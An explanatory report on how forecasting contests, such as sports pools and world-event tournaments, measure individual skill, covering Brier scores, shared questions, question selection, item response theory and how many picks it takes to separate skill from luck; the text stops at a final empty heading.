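# Persistent forecasting skill in individuals, and how fixed-outcome contests measure it

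## What are persistent forecasting skill and fixed-outcome contests?

Persistent forecasting skill is a stable difference between people in how accurately they predict events, which persists when they face new questions. For example, when a colleague wins the office football pool, the others may wonder whether to expect the same winner next year. They probably should if the colleague understands football better than they do, but not if the win was just luck. Usually both skill and luck contribute, so the office needs to estimate how much each mattered.

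The mathematics department at York has run a contest of this kind on soccer's World Cup and European Championship for many years. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) reports that he won the first one, in 2010, with back-of-the-envelope estimates, but did much worse once colleagues began to use data from the sport's governing bodies. MacKay thinks the 2010 win was probably luck.

### Why sport supplies so many contests

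A fixed-outcome contest asks people to predict events whose results are public, definite and unaffected by the predictions. In the standard form, all entrants predict the same events, since otherwise someone could appear skilled by answering easier questions.

Sport fits this description unusually well. Singleton, Reade and Brown (2019), in *Going with your Gut*, give four reasons for using it to study forecasting. First, people make many forecasts of many similar events. Second, the forecasts do not change the results, leaving aside corruption, whereas a forecast of a company's sales or share price may well influence them. Third, news about teams and players is free and spreads widely. Fourth, a match ends at a known time with a result that needs no interpretation. One season of the English Premier League, the top division of English soccer, has 380 matches.

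### The main formats

In a winner pool, entrants pick the winner of each game, and whoever gets the most right wins the prize. Pools on the National Football League (NFL), the main American football competition, often run week by week. Anyone who always picks the favourite will do fairly well, so a good score doesn't necessarily reflect much knowledge.

Picks against a point spread remove that easy advantage. The spread is the handicap a bookmaker gives the weaker team. When the New England Patriots were 6.5-point favourites over the Pittsburgh Steelers, a pick of the Patriots was correct only if they won by seven points or more. This example comes from Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, which describes a contest at the Wharton business school where entrants made 239 such picks over 16 weeks. Stekler, Sendor and Verlander (2009), in *Issues in Sports Forecasting*, write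 that bookmakers set the spread to attract equal money on both sides, whereas Data Colada holds that they mainly want each side to have a 50% chance of winning the bet. The difference matters little to entrants, because either way flipping a coin would get about half the picks right and it is hard to do better.

In a bracket contest, entrants predict the winner of every game in a knockout tournament before the first game starts. The best-known example is for the American college basketball championship, "March Madness". The statistics magazine Significance explains that the championship consists of four regional tournaments of 16 teams each, whose winners play two more rounds for the title. Most pools award more points for correct picks in later rounds. If an entrant's predicted champion loses early, the entrant misses the points for that game and for every later game they picked that team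 to win.

Exact-score games require more detailed forecasts. On Superbru, the online platform that Singleton and colleagues studied, players forecast the score of each Premier League match. A wrong result earns nothing, the right result earns 1 point, the right result with a close score earns 1.5, and the exact score earns 3. A score counts as close if the error in the goal difference plus half the error in the total number of goals is 1.5 or less. For example, if a player forecasts 2–1 and the match ends 3–1, both errors are one goal, so the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the forecast counts as close.

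Finally, entrants may state probabilities, as they do at York, where everyone submits a chance of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. Forecasting tournaments on world events use the same format. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) models these tournaments with 100 questions, about as many as real ones have. A probability gives more information than a pick. If two people expect Brazil to win, one at 55% and the other at 95%, their entries in a winner pool would be identical.

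### Accuracy, performance and skill

Accuracy, performance and skill are distinct, though people often use the words interchangeably. A forecast's accuracy is how close it came to what happened. Performance is an entrant's record over a contest, which depends on the entrant and the questions, and also on the opponents when rank or prizes are at stake. Skill is the stable trait that makes some people more accurate than others on average. People can't observe skill directly, so they infer it from performance.

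MacKay's later results show why the inference is difficult. A fall in the rankings might mean that MacKay's good luck had ended, or that colleagues with better data had become stronger opponents. In the second case, MacKay's rank could drop without any change in skill.

The standard way to reason about this comes from the theory of psychological testing:

observed score = true level + luck

The true level is the score a person would average over a very large number of similar contests. Luck is the person's score in one contest minus their true level. Chance, a magazine of the American Statistical Association, defines luck as doing better or worse than average "due solely to chance". In the model, luck averages zero over many contests.

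Using the model requires a measure of how widely scores vary, usually the standard deviation. This is the typical distance of scores from their average, calculated by averaging the squared distances and taking the square root. Its square, the variance, is convenient because the variances of independent components can be added together.

Suppose that in a made-up office pool, the colleagues' true levels have a standard deviation of 3 correct picks and luck has a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 9 and 16, so observed scores have a variance of 25. Lasting differences between people account for 9/25, or 0.36, of that variance, and this share is the contest's reliability. If the winner finishes 10 picks above the office average, the best estimate of the winner's true level is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 picks above average, and the other 6.4 picks were probably luck. The office should expect this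 colleague to beat the average again next year, but by much less.

This pull towards the average is regression to the mean. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* illustrates it with a simulation in which 25 people each predict 12 tosses of a fair coin. Most get between 5 and 8 right, and one gets 10. Because the task is pure chance, the best prediction for that person's next attempt is 6, the same as for everyone else. Lane then replaces half the tosses with true/false questions on world history. A person who scores 10 out of 12 on this mixed test probably knows some history and also guessed well on the coins. Only the knowledge of history carries over to a second test, so the expected second score is between 10 and the average.

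Regression is therefore compatible with real skill, and it does not mean that anyone became less skilled. Lane cites the ten baseball players with the highest batting averages in 1998. Seven had lower averages in 1999, and the group's average fell by 33 points (a player who hits safely in 30% of attempts has an average of 300 points). Most still had excellent seasons. Three improved, since regression describes what to expect on average and some individuals will not follow it. Regression also occurs at the bottom of the table, where people who finished last were probably unlucky as well as weak.

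### Better than what?

A person who "can predict football" may predict better than chance, better than other contest entrants, or better than the market, meaning the forecast implied by bookmakers' odds or point spreads. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

Chance is the easiest baseline to beat, and it is a weak one for a winner pool because some easily available rules also beat it comfortably. Boulier and Stekler (2003), in *Predicting the outcomes of National Football League games*, checked the published picks of the *New York Times* sports editor for 1,212 games between 1994 and 2000. The editor picked the winner 59.7% of the time, well above what coin-tossing could plausibly produce. But home teams won 61.1% of those games, so always picking the home team would have done slightly better, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The team that the betting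 market favoured won 65.8% of the time.

Beating the other entrants depends on who they are and what they are trying to do, since contests with prizes do not always reward the most accurate forecast. *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools* points out that favourites attract a disproportionate share of entries, so in a large pool an entrant can do better by picking some upsets. Winning that way takes skill at playing the pool, which is different from skill at predicting games.

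An entrant can outscore others in a forecasting contest by choosing a good source and copying it. The runner-up in the 2010 York contest, an eminent pure mathematician who headed the department, submitted probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds throughout. Those forecasts beat everyone's except MacKay's, but they could not beat the market because they were the market's own. A winner of the Wharton contest took every pick from a published statistical rating of the teams and outscored colleagues who relied on their own judgement.

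The betting market is the hardest standard for forecasters to beat. Stekler and colleagues review a large study of American football experts, covering nearly 18,000 forecasts from the 2000 and 2001 seasons. The experts picked about 62% of winners, against 66% for the market. Against the point spread, which already reflects the market's information, they were right 50% of the time. Stekler and colleagues find no evidence that experts consistently outperform the market in any of the sports they cover. But these results are mostly group averages, and a group that averages 50% could include a few people who are reliably right 54% of the time. Finding them requires following the same individuals from one contest to the next.

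### The Brier score

Picks can be scored by counting the correct ones, but probabilities need a scoring rule. The most common rule, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a method that gave forecasters no reason to say something other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An entrant's overall score is the average over all questions.

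Take one match and two forecasters. Anna gives the home team a 70% chance of winning and Ben gives it 55%.

| | Home team wins | Home team does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (70%) | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Ben (55%) | (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 | (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 |

Lower is better, so Anna comes out ahead if the home team wins, and pays for her confidence if it does not.

Whether Anna or Ben is the better forecaster depends on the true probability, which nobody knows. Suppose it is 60%. Aldous shows that the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true probability and q the stated one. The first term, 0.24 here, is the same for everyone who answers the question. The second term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, which is 0.01 for Anna and 0.0025 for Ben. Ben's forecast is better, but Anna will get the better score six times out of ten,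 because the home team wins that often. The rule suited Brier's purpose because the penalty is zero when q equals p, so forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

Published Brier scores come in several versions that can't be compared directly. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. A 70% forecast of rain is also a 30% forecast of no rain, so the same error counts twice. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that, for yes-or-no events, this gives double the simpler score that counts the error once, on a scale from 0 to 2. MacKay halves the total and puts a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. This report uses the scale from 0 to 1, on which lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A pick made without a probability counts as a forecast made with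 complete certainty, so it scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and the average is the share of wrong picks. The Brier scores that Boulier and Stekler report, 0.403 for the newspaper's editor and 0.342 for the market, therefore mean that the editor was wrong 40.3% of the time and the market 34.2%.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Some contests compare entrants with each other. SportsPredict, which runs a soccer contest, awards or deducts points based on the gap between an entrant's score and the field's average. An entrant who scores 0.350 when the average is 0.200 loses 15 points. Forecasters can also be compared with a chosen baseline using a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. A skill score of 0 means the forecaster matched the baseline, and 1 means the forecasts were perfect.

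MacKay won the 2010 contest at York with an average score of 0.298 over the 64 World Cup matches (with the sign reversed, so lower is better). Giving a win, a draw and a loss a probability of one third each in every match would have scored 0.333, and against that baseline MacKay's skill score is a little over 0.10. The head of department, who used the bookmakers' probabilities, scored only 0.002 worse than MacKay, whose skill score against that baseline is less than 0.01. MacKay's rule of thumb is that the winner of such a contest is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin is more than 0.02, which is ten times the margin at York.

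## Why should every entrant answer the same questions?

MacKay could directly compare the scores of colleagues at York because they had all forecast the same 64 matches. If one colleague had forecast only matches between strong and weak teams, and another only matches between evenly matched teams, the difference between their scores would have depended on the matches as well as on the forecasters.

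### Difficulty cancels

The formula used for Anna and Ben, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², shows why. It follows from the fact that an entrant scores (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

Adding and subtracting p² turns the right-hand side into the formula. Over a whole question set, the expected total is

Σp(1 − p) + Σ(q − p)²

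where Σ means adding up over all the questions.

The first sum measures how difficult the questions are, and the entrant can't change it. A game that could go either way adds 0.25, a game with a 90% favourite adds 0.09, and a certainty adds nothing. Aldous calls this part "irreducible randomness". The second sum is the penalty for wrong probabilities. If two entrants answer the same questions, subtracting one total from the other cancels the first sum and leaves only the difference in their penalties.

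If entrants answer different questions, the first sum stays in the comparison and can easily outweigh the second. Suppose Cara's forecasts are always 5 percentage points from the true probability and Dan's are 20 points from it. The table gives their expected Brier scores per game (lower is better).

| | Close games (60% favourite) | One-sided games (90% favourite) | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
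| Cara (5 points out) | 0.2425 | 0.0925 | 0.1675 |
| Dan (20 points out) | 0.2800 | 0.1300 | 0.2050 |

Cara scores better than Dan in every column. But if Cara forecasts only close games and Dan only one-sided ones, Cara's 0.2425 looks much worse than Dan's 0.13. The two kinds of game differ in difficulty by 0.15, four times the difference due to skill.

An entrant's accuracy on picks also depends on which games they choose. Someone who picks only favourites with a 90% chance of winning will get about 90% right, while an expert who picks only close games may not reach 60%. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about politics, where a forecast about a candidate earns the same score whether the race is tight or the candidate is unopposed.

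### Shared luck cancels too

Using the same questions also takes much of the luck out of a comparison. Say two entrants in a pool predict the winner of each of the 272 games in an NFL regular season, and they disagree on 40. An upset in one of the other 232 games affects both scores equally, so only the 40 disputed games can change the gap between them.

In each disputed game exactly one of the two is right, so the gap moves up or down by one game. If they are equally skilled, each move is like a coin toss, with a variance of 1. Over 40 disputed games the variances add up to 40, so the gap has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6 games.

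Now suppose the two had picked from separate sets of 272 games, so that their results were independent. A pick with a two-in-three chance of being right has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22. The 544 picks would have a total variance of about 121 and a standard deviation of 11 games.

This matters if one entrant really is better. Suppose the better entrant wins 60% of the disputed games, for an expected lead of 24 − 16 = 8. The better entrant will then finish behind about 7% of the time if the standard deviation of the lead is about 6, and about 22% of the time if it is 11.

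However, the 232 games on which they agree cannot be used to tell which of them is better. If nearly everyone in a pool picks the favourites, a season of 272 games may contain only a few dozen useful comparisons.

The same reasoning works for probabilities. MacKay shows that if two people forecast q and r for an event with probability p, the gap between their Brier scores has a variance of 4p(1 − p)(q − r)². This is zero if they agree and grows as their forecasts move apart. We don't know p, but 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. So if two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the gap between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For 100 questions and a typical difference of 10 percentage points, that is 0.01. Doubling this figure gives MacKay's rule of thumb about a winning margin of 0.02.

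Suppose two people forecast 65% and 75% for games whose true probability is 70%. If they forecast the same 100 games, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores is about 0.009. If each forecasts a separate set of 100 such games, it is about 0.027, or about three times as large.

### Scores from different contests

A forecaster's score in one contest is therefore a poor guide to how they would rank in another. In Aldous's model tournament, the true probabilities of 100 questions are spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and a perfect forecaster has an expected total of 16.75. If every question were a coin toss, a perfect forecaster would score 25. Someone whose forecasts were off by 25 percentage points on every question in the first tournament would expect to score 16.75 + 6.25 = 23. Because lower scores are better, they would appear to beat the perfect forecaster in the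 coin-toss tournament.

Dividing by a baseline, as a skill score does, doesn't solve the problem, because two equally good forecasters would still get different skill scores if they answered different questions. MacKay explains why, using the example of rain forecasts in two places. Always forecasting 50% where it rains on half of all days gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, and always forecasting 10% where it rains on one day in ten gives 0.09. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score in either place. After division by the baseline, the same error lowers the skill score by 0.04 in the wet place and 0.11 in the dry one.

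Dividing by a baseline forecast's score can also undermine the incentive to be honest. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it rewards honesty, as the Brier score does. MacKay notes that a skill score can lose this property if the baseline is scored on the same events, because the divisor then depends on the outcomes. MacKay concludes that there is "no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments" when the events and their frequencies differ.

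### How entrants come to answer different questions

Even within a single contest, entrants may not answer the same questions. The economist Steven Levitt studied a football contest in which bettors chose which games to bet on. Tournaments on world events usually let entrants choose their questions too, as the Hybrid Forecasting Competition did in 2018.

Bo and colleagues analysed data from the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments on geopolitical events from 2011. Over three years, more than 4,300 people made forecasts on more than 300 events, but the average forecaster answered only 55 questions a year. Almost 66% of the possible forecasts were missing. Bo and colleagues think it is safe to assume that people favoured events they found easy or knew something about, which would make them look more skilled than they were.

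Entrants may also have an incentive to skip questions. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that ranking people by their average Brier score rewards avoiding uncertain events. If an event has a true probability of 30%, even a forecaster who knows that probability exactly has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster whose average is 0.16 should therefore expect to worsen it by answering. The same is true for any event with a probability between 20% and 80%, so this forecaster would do better to skip those questions. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen the average whatever happened.

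Waiting is a subtler way to get easier questions. Suppose a question is open for ten days and news on day six makes the answer much clearer. Farah forecasts 60% for the first five days and 90% for the last five. Greg waits until day six and then forecasts 90%. The event happens. Farah's average Brier score over the ten days is 0.085, while Greg's over his five days is 0.01, though Greg never knew anything that Farah didn't. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out that the Brier score in most tournament research has this flaw, since it counts only the days after a person's first forecast.

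Attempts to correct for timing can create new problems. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used a score that compared a forecaster with the crowd's median score each day, then multiplied the result by the share of days on which the forecaster had a forecast in place. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives an example with a two-day question about an event that does happen. Someone who forecasts 25% on both days gets a worse score than someone who forecasts 25% only on the second day, even though the second person had more information before making a first forecast. Forecasters who expect to do worse than the crowd can therefore improve their scores by waiting as long as possible to forecast.

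Sempere and Lawsen found a more serious fault in this kind of score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it happens, the question closes, and the forecasts from those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no", and those forecasts count for only 2/52 of the score. A high early forecast therefore improves the score a lot if the event happens and worsens it only slightly if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by saying 74%.

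A sports pool can avoid most of this by setting one deadline before kick-off. Even then, someone who enters on Sunday may know about an injury that someone who entered on Tuesday did not know about.

### Comparing entrants with their peers

If organisers can't make everyone answer the same questions, they can try to adjust the scores. The simplest way is to score only the questions that everyone answered. But Bo and colleagues note that the more forecasters there are, the fewer questions they all have in common. Two financial analysts may have none in common if one covers car makers and the other telecoms.

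Another approach compares each entrant with the others who answered the same question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe a standardised version:

(entrant's score − average score on the question) / standard deviation of scores on the question

Suppose the average Brier score on a question is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05. An entrant who scores 0.10 gets −2, or two standard deviations better than average. The entrant's overall score is the average of these standardized scores across all questions. Subtracting each question's average removes the effect of its difficulty and much of the shared luck, since a surprising outcome worsens most entrants' scores.

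Standardizing scores within each question works well if the people who answer each question are about equally good. If the strongest forecasters choose the hardest questions, an average result among them will look no better than an average result among beginners. Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts scores when almost everyone gives the same forecast, because the standard deviation is then tiny and a trivial difference can produce an extreme score.

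Comparing forecasters with their peers doesn't remove the reward for skipping questions either. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a crowd that puts an event at 5% and a forecaster who knows it won't happen. The forecaster can beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025, which would lower the average margin of anyone who usually beats the crowd by more. Adding up the margins instead of averaging them solves that problem but encourages people to copy the crowd on questions they know nothing about, because an average forecast scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. If two people forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Someone who copies the crowd therefore gains a little on each question where forecasters disagree.

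Organisers can also fill each gap with the crowd's forecast. This reduces the reward for picking easy questions, but it pulls entrants' scores towards the crowd's. Someone who beats the crowd by 0.04 per question and answers half of them will appear to beat it by only 0.02. A weak forecaster who answers few questions will look almost as good as the crowd. Schuler and colleagues (2025) note that filling in the missing days doesn't fully remove the advantage of waiting, because the crowd's forecast usually improves as news arrives and the late entrant gets credit for the improvement.

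Schuler and colleagues prefer to give later days more weight because they consider errors less excusable when more information is available. In data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, weights that rose steadily over time gave superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's top 2%, better scores than other rules did. This is some evidence for the method, but choosing the weights still requires judging which mistakes matter most.

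### Using entrants who overlap

Another method estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of people who answered several questions. Suppose Cara forecasts only the close games from the earlier table, Dan forecasts only the one-sided games, and Emma forecasts both. Emma scores 0.25 on the close games and 0.10 on the one-sided ones, so the close games appear to be 0.15 harder. Adding 0.15 to Dan's 0.13 gives 0.28, which is worse than Cara's 0.2425, so Cara now correctly ranks ahead of him.

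With many entrants, statisticians can estimate all the adjustments at once using a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, uses this model for some of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the project stopped ranking by raw Brier scores because entrants were answering different sets of questions.

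The adjustment is only as reliable as the overlap it uses, which in the example depends entirely on Emma. If she was lucky on the one-sided games, or knew more about those teams, Dan's adjusted score would be wrong. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in 2024 while newer AI systems answer entirely different ones, which makes the comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the ranking, but the objection is fair.

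### Item response theory

The fixed effects model treats every question as equally useful for telling good forecasters from bad ones. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, drops that assumption. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates people of different skill. A person whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right.

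If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 3, two people with skills of 1 and −1 have about a 95% and a 5% chance of being right, so an answer is very informative about skill. If the discrimination is 0.2, their chances are 55% and 45%, and an answer provides little information. Raising the difficulty lowers both people's chances.

Bo and colleagues adapted this idea to Brier scores. They rounded forecasts to six evenly spaced values from 0% to 100% and modelled the chance that a person of given skill would get each possible score. They then estimated each person's skill from a weighted sum of their Brier scores, giving more weight to questions that better distinguish between more and less skilled forecasters.

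They then used results from the Good Judgment Project's first three years to predict 130 forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth. The model's skill estimates accounted for 39% of the variance in those scores, compared with 37% for past Brier scores. The improvement is small, perhaps because these forecasters had answered most of the same questions, so there was little to correct.

Simulations showed more clearly how missing answers affect the model's skill estimates. Bo and colleagues created 300 artificial forecasters with known skills and had them answer 157 questions. With complete data, the correlation between true and estimated skill was 0.97. With 80% of the answers missing, it was still 0.88 if the gaps were random and 0.85 if they depended on skill. But the simulated answers came from the model itself, so these results show how well the method works when its assumptions are true.

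Those assumptions are hard to meet. One is that all the questions draw on a single skill, so that a question is hard or easy in the same way for everyone. This is likely to be false when people choose questions they know about, since an election in Brazil may be easy to forecast for a Brazilian journalist and hard for everyone else. And when two groups have no questions or forecasters in common, like the car and telecoms analysts, the model can compare them only by assuming that both come from the same population.

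Unlike a correct exam answer, an excellent forecast can score badly because an unlikely event happened. The model estimates difficulty from people's scores, so a surprising outcome may make a question look hard. In Bo and colleagues' data, the model fitted poorly for 13 of the 32 events that broke with the status quo, compared with 7 of the 120 that did not. The poorly fitted events also had low discrimination on average, so they counted for less in the estimates of skill. This limits how much surprises distort those estimates, but it also gives little credit to forecasters who foresaw them.

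### Is choosing questions part of the skill?

All these methods treat the choice of questions as a nuisance, but choosing well is arguably part of being a good forecaster. An investor doesn't have to value every company, and a bettor doesn't have to bet on every game. Both can do well by recognising the few cases in which they know more than others. A contest that makes everyone answer every question gives them no chance to show that skill.

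Some evidence supports this view. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found that adding people's choice of questions to a model of their forecasts helped estimate their ability. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones. *Making a Wiser Crowd* reports that crowds were more accurate when their members could choose which questions to answer. Atanasov and Himmelstein also list question choice as a possible sign of skill. One measure, which they credit to Bennett and Steyvers (2022), is how often people skip questions that have no correct answer, such as one about the symptoms of an invented disease. Someone who answers such a question confidently is probably a poor judge of their own knowledge.

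Sempere and Lawsen take the opposite view, arguing that if people need answers to certain questions, a contest shouldn't reward forecasters for finding easier ones. The two sides are partly talking about different abilities: knowing where one has an advantage, which is useful, and finding 95% favourites, which only improves a badly designed score. The finding by Merkle and colleagues isn't clear evidence of either ability, because people may answer more questions out of enthusiasm or because they have more free time.

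A fixed question set can capture some of this self-knowledge if entrants give probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about a game can say 50%, or repeat the bookmakers' odds, and save bold forecasts for games they understand. In a winner pool they must name a team even when they know nothing, and a guess counts as much as a pick they are sure of. A fixed set can't measure the ability to find promising questions. To measure that fairly, a contest could ask everyone to forecast every game and mark in advance the games where they expect to beat the market. The organisers could then compare each person's results on their marked games with their results on the rest, and with everyone else's results on those same marked games.

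## How much can luck do in one season of picks?

Equally able entrants in a pool will finish with different scores because of luck, even when they all predict the same games. The size of those differences depends mostly on how many picks they make.

### The spread of pick totals

A pick with a chance p of being right has a variance of p(1 − p), so the number of correct picks out of n independent ones has a standard deviation of

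√(np(1 − p))

Statisticians call this pattern of totals the binomial distribution.

The SuperContest, a Las Vegas contest with a $1,500 entry fee, asks entrants to pick five NFL games a week against the point spread, for a total of 85 picks over 17 weeks. Entrants who tossed a coin for each pick would average 42.5 correct picks, with a standard deviation of √(85 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 4.6 picks (5.4 percentage points). About 95% of them would get between 34 and 51 right, or 40% to 60%.

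Now take a winner pool covering all 272 games of an NFL season, and an entrant with a 65% chance of getting each game right. The expected total is about 177, and the standard deviation is √(272 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 8 games. That is only 2.9 percentage points, because luck shrinks as a share of the total when the number of picks grows. It shrinks slowly, though, and halving it takes four times as many picks. (The real figure is a little below 8, since some games have a heavy favourite and so are less uncertain than the average suggests.)

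*Mitch Goldich SuperContest pick tracker* lists the picks Goldich has made under the contest's rules since 2014, without paying to enter. Goldich got 40.6% right in 2017, 61.7% in 2024 and 53.9% in 2025, and about 51.4% over all 12 full seasons. If Goldich had that same overall chance of being right on every pick, the seasonal rates would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The actual figure is about 6.5, and luck alone would produce a spread at least that wide about one time in eight, so the rates could have varied this much without any change in Goldich's skill.

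### The best of many entrants

The winner of a pool has the best of many scores, which is usually a lucky one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper about rankings of AI models, proves this for entrants of equal ability. Suppose each of 50 independent entrants has a 1% chance of scoring above some mark. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one does.

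With this many picks, the binomial distribution is close to the bell-shaped normal distribution, for which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the expected top score. The best of 50 should be 2.25 standard deviations above the average. If 50 people pick the winners of 272 games by tossing coins, they should average 136 correct picks, with a standard deviation of 8.25, so the best of them should get about 136 + 2.25 × 8.25, or 155 games right, which is 57%.

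For larger fields of n entrants, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of standard deviations as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The table applies these results to contests among coin-tossers, with values rounded to whole picks.

| Entrants | Standard deviations above average | Best score out of 85 | Best score out of 272 |
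|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 50 (59%) | 149 (55%) |
| 50 | 2.25 | 53 (62%) | 155 (57%) |
| 100 | 2.51 | 54 (64%) | 157 (58%) |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 57 (67%) | 163 (60%) |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 60 (71%) | 168 (62%) |

Each tenfold increase in entrants adds less to the expected top score than the one before. The top score is also more predictable than any one entrant's score. Over a 272-game season, the best score among 50 coin-tossers has a standard deviation of less than 4 games, against more than 8 for each individual, according to the second formula in Balakrishnan and colleagues. An office of 50 coin-tossers can therefore expect a winning score of about 57% nearly every year, but can't predict who will win.

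Real entrants don't pick independently, which lowers the top score somewhat, because entries that share a pick get the same result on it. In one week of the 2026 SuperContest, 47.5% of the 590 entries took the Detroit Lions (Cash 2026, *Westgate SuperContest Picks Week 13*).

The same arithmetic means that a better entrant will often lose. TeamRankings' *How To Win A Football Pick ‘Em (#1 of 4)* describes a computer that gets 55% of its picks right against the spread, competing with 49 monkeys who pick at random over 256 games. At least one monkey beats the computer about 70% of the time. The computer needs a success rate of 57% to be more likely than not to win the pool, and at 60% it wins four years out of five. Even at 55%, though, it wins about 30% of the time, far more often than the 2% for an average entrant in a pool of 50. TeamRankings, which publishes advice for pool entrants, rightly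 objects to the idea that a win by someone who knows little about football proves these contests are all luck.

### How many picks it takes to show skill

Skill matters more relative to luck over a longer record. Someone with a 55% success rate can expect about 4 more correct picks out of 85 than someone guessing at 50%, a difference of slightly less than one standard deviation. Over 850 picks, the expected difference is about 42, or nearly three standard deviations. In online poker, too, whether skill outweighs chance depends on how many hands people play, according to the study *Beyond Chance?*.

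To work out how many picks are enough, we have to choose how often we are willing to be wrong. A common choice is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. "Two-sided 5%" means that if someone is only tossing coins, the test will wrongly report that they are better or worse than chance 5% of the time. "80% power" means that if their true success rate is the one we are looking for, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For comparing a success rate p with 50%, the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a guide written for factories checking their share of defective products, becomes

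n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.55, the numerator is about 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring that gives about 780 picks.

| True success rate | Picks needed | Seasons of 85 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | about 3,400 | 40 |
| 55% | about 780 | 9.2 |
| 57% | about 400 | 4.7 |
| 60% | about 190 | 2.3 |

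The first row shows 52.4% because a bettor who wins at that rate breaks even on the usual terms. Bookmakers typically ask for a stake of $110 to win $100, so a bettor who wins a fraction p of bets breaks even when 100p = 110(1 − p), which gives p = 110/210. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) gives the same figure, 52.38%. It would take 40 SuperContest seasons to show that someone picking at exactly this rate was doing better than a coin flip.

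Showing that a bettor can make money is harder than showing that they can beat a coin, because they must win more than 52.4% of their picks to profit, not just more than 50%. A bettor with a true win rate of 55% would need about 2,900 picks, or 34 seasons, to pass the same test against 52.4%.

A more lenient test needs slightly fewer picks. The test in whirligigbear's *Are You Good or Just Up?* looks only for results better than chance and needs 617 picks to detect a 55% success rate, which is still more than seven seasons of picks.

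All these figures assume that the picks are independent. Someone who thinks the market underrates the Lions and picks them every week makes 17 picks, but those picks largely test one opinion. The figures also assume that we chose the person before seeing the results. If we test everyone in a pool of 50 coin-tossers, there is a 72% chance that at least one will appear significantly better than chance. A pool's winner should therefore have to pass a stricter test, or the same test on new games.

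Bets at long odds require even larger samples. A fair bet on a horse with a 10% chance of winning has nine times the variance of a fair even-money bet of the same size, because most of the returns come from a few big wins. Matthew Browne's group at CQ University in Australia simulated equal bets on randomly selected horses, using data from 211 races. Medical Xpress' *Think you're an expert bettor?* (2014) reports their conclusion that a gambler would need more than 10,000 bets, with net returns above 9%, to count as an expert. Browne thinks someone who is 20% ahead after 1,000 races was "probably just lucky".

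### Unremarkable records

With samples this small, a mediocre season is also poor evidence that someone lacks skill. An entrant with a true success rate of 55% against the spread would be an excellent bettor, but would still have about an 18% chance of getting fewer than half of a season's 85 picks right. They would have only about a 15% chance of getting 52 or more right, a score that a coin-tosser reaches about once in 40 seasons.

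A failure to find skill can therefore be weak evidence that none exists. The basketball statistician behind KenPom looked at 515 SuperContest entrants after 45 picks each, found that only two had won at least 32, and took this as a sign that the entrants were effectively tossing coins. Coin-tossing would produce 1.7 such scores on average. But if a tenth of the entrants had a 55% chance of winning each pick, the average would rise only to 2.6, so two would be unsurprising in either case.

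### What a pick leaves out

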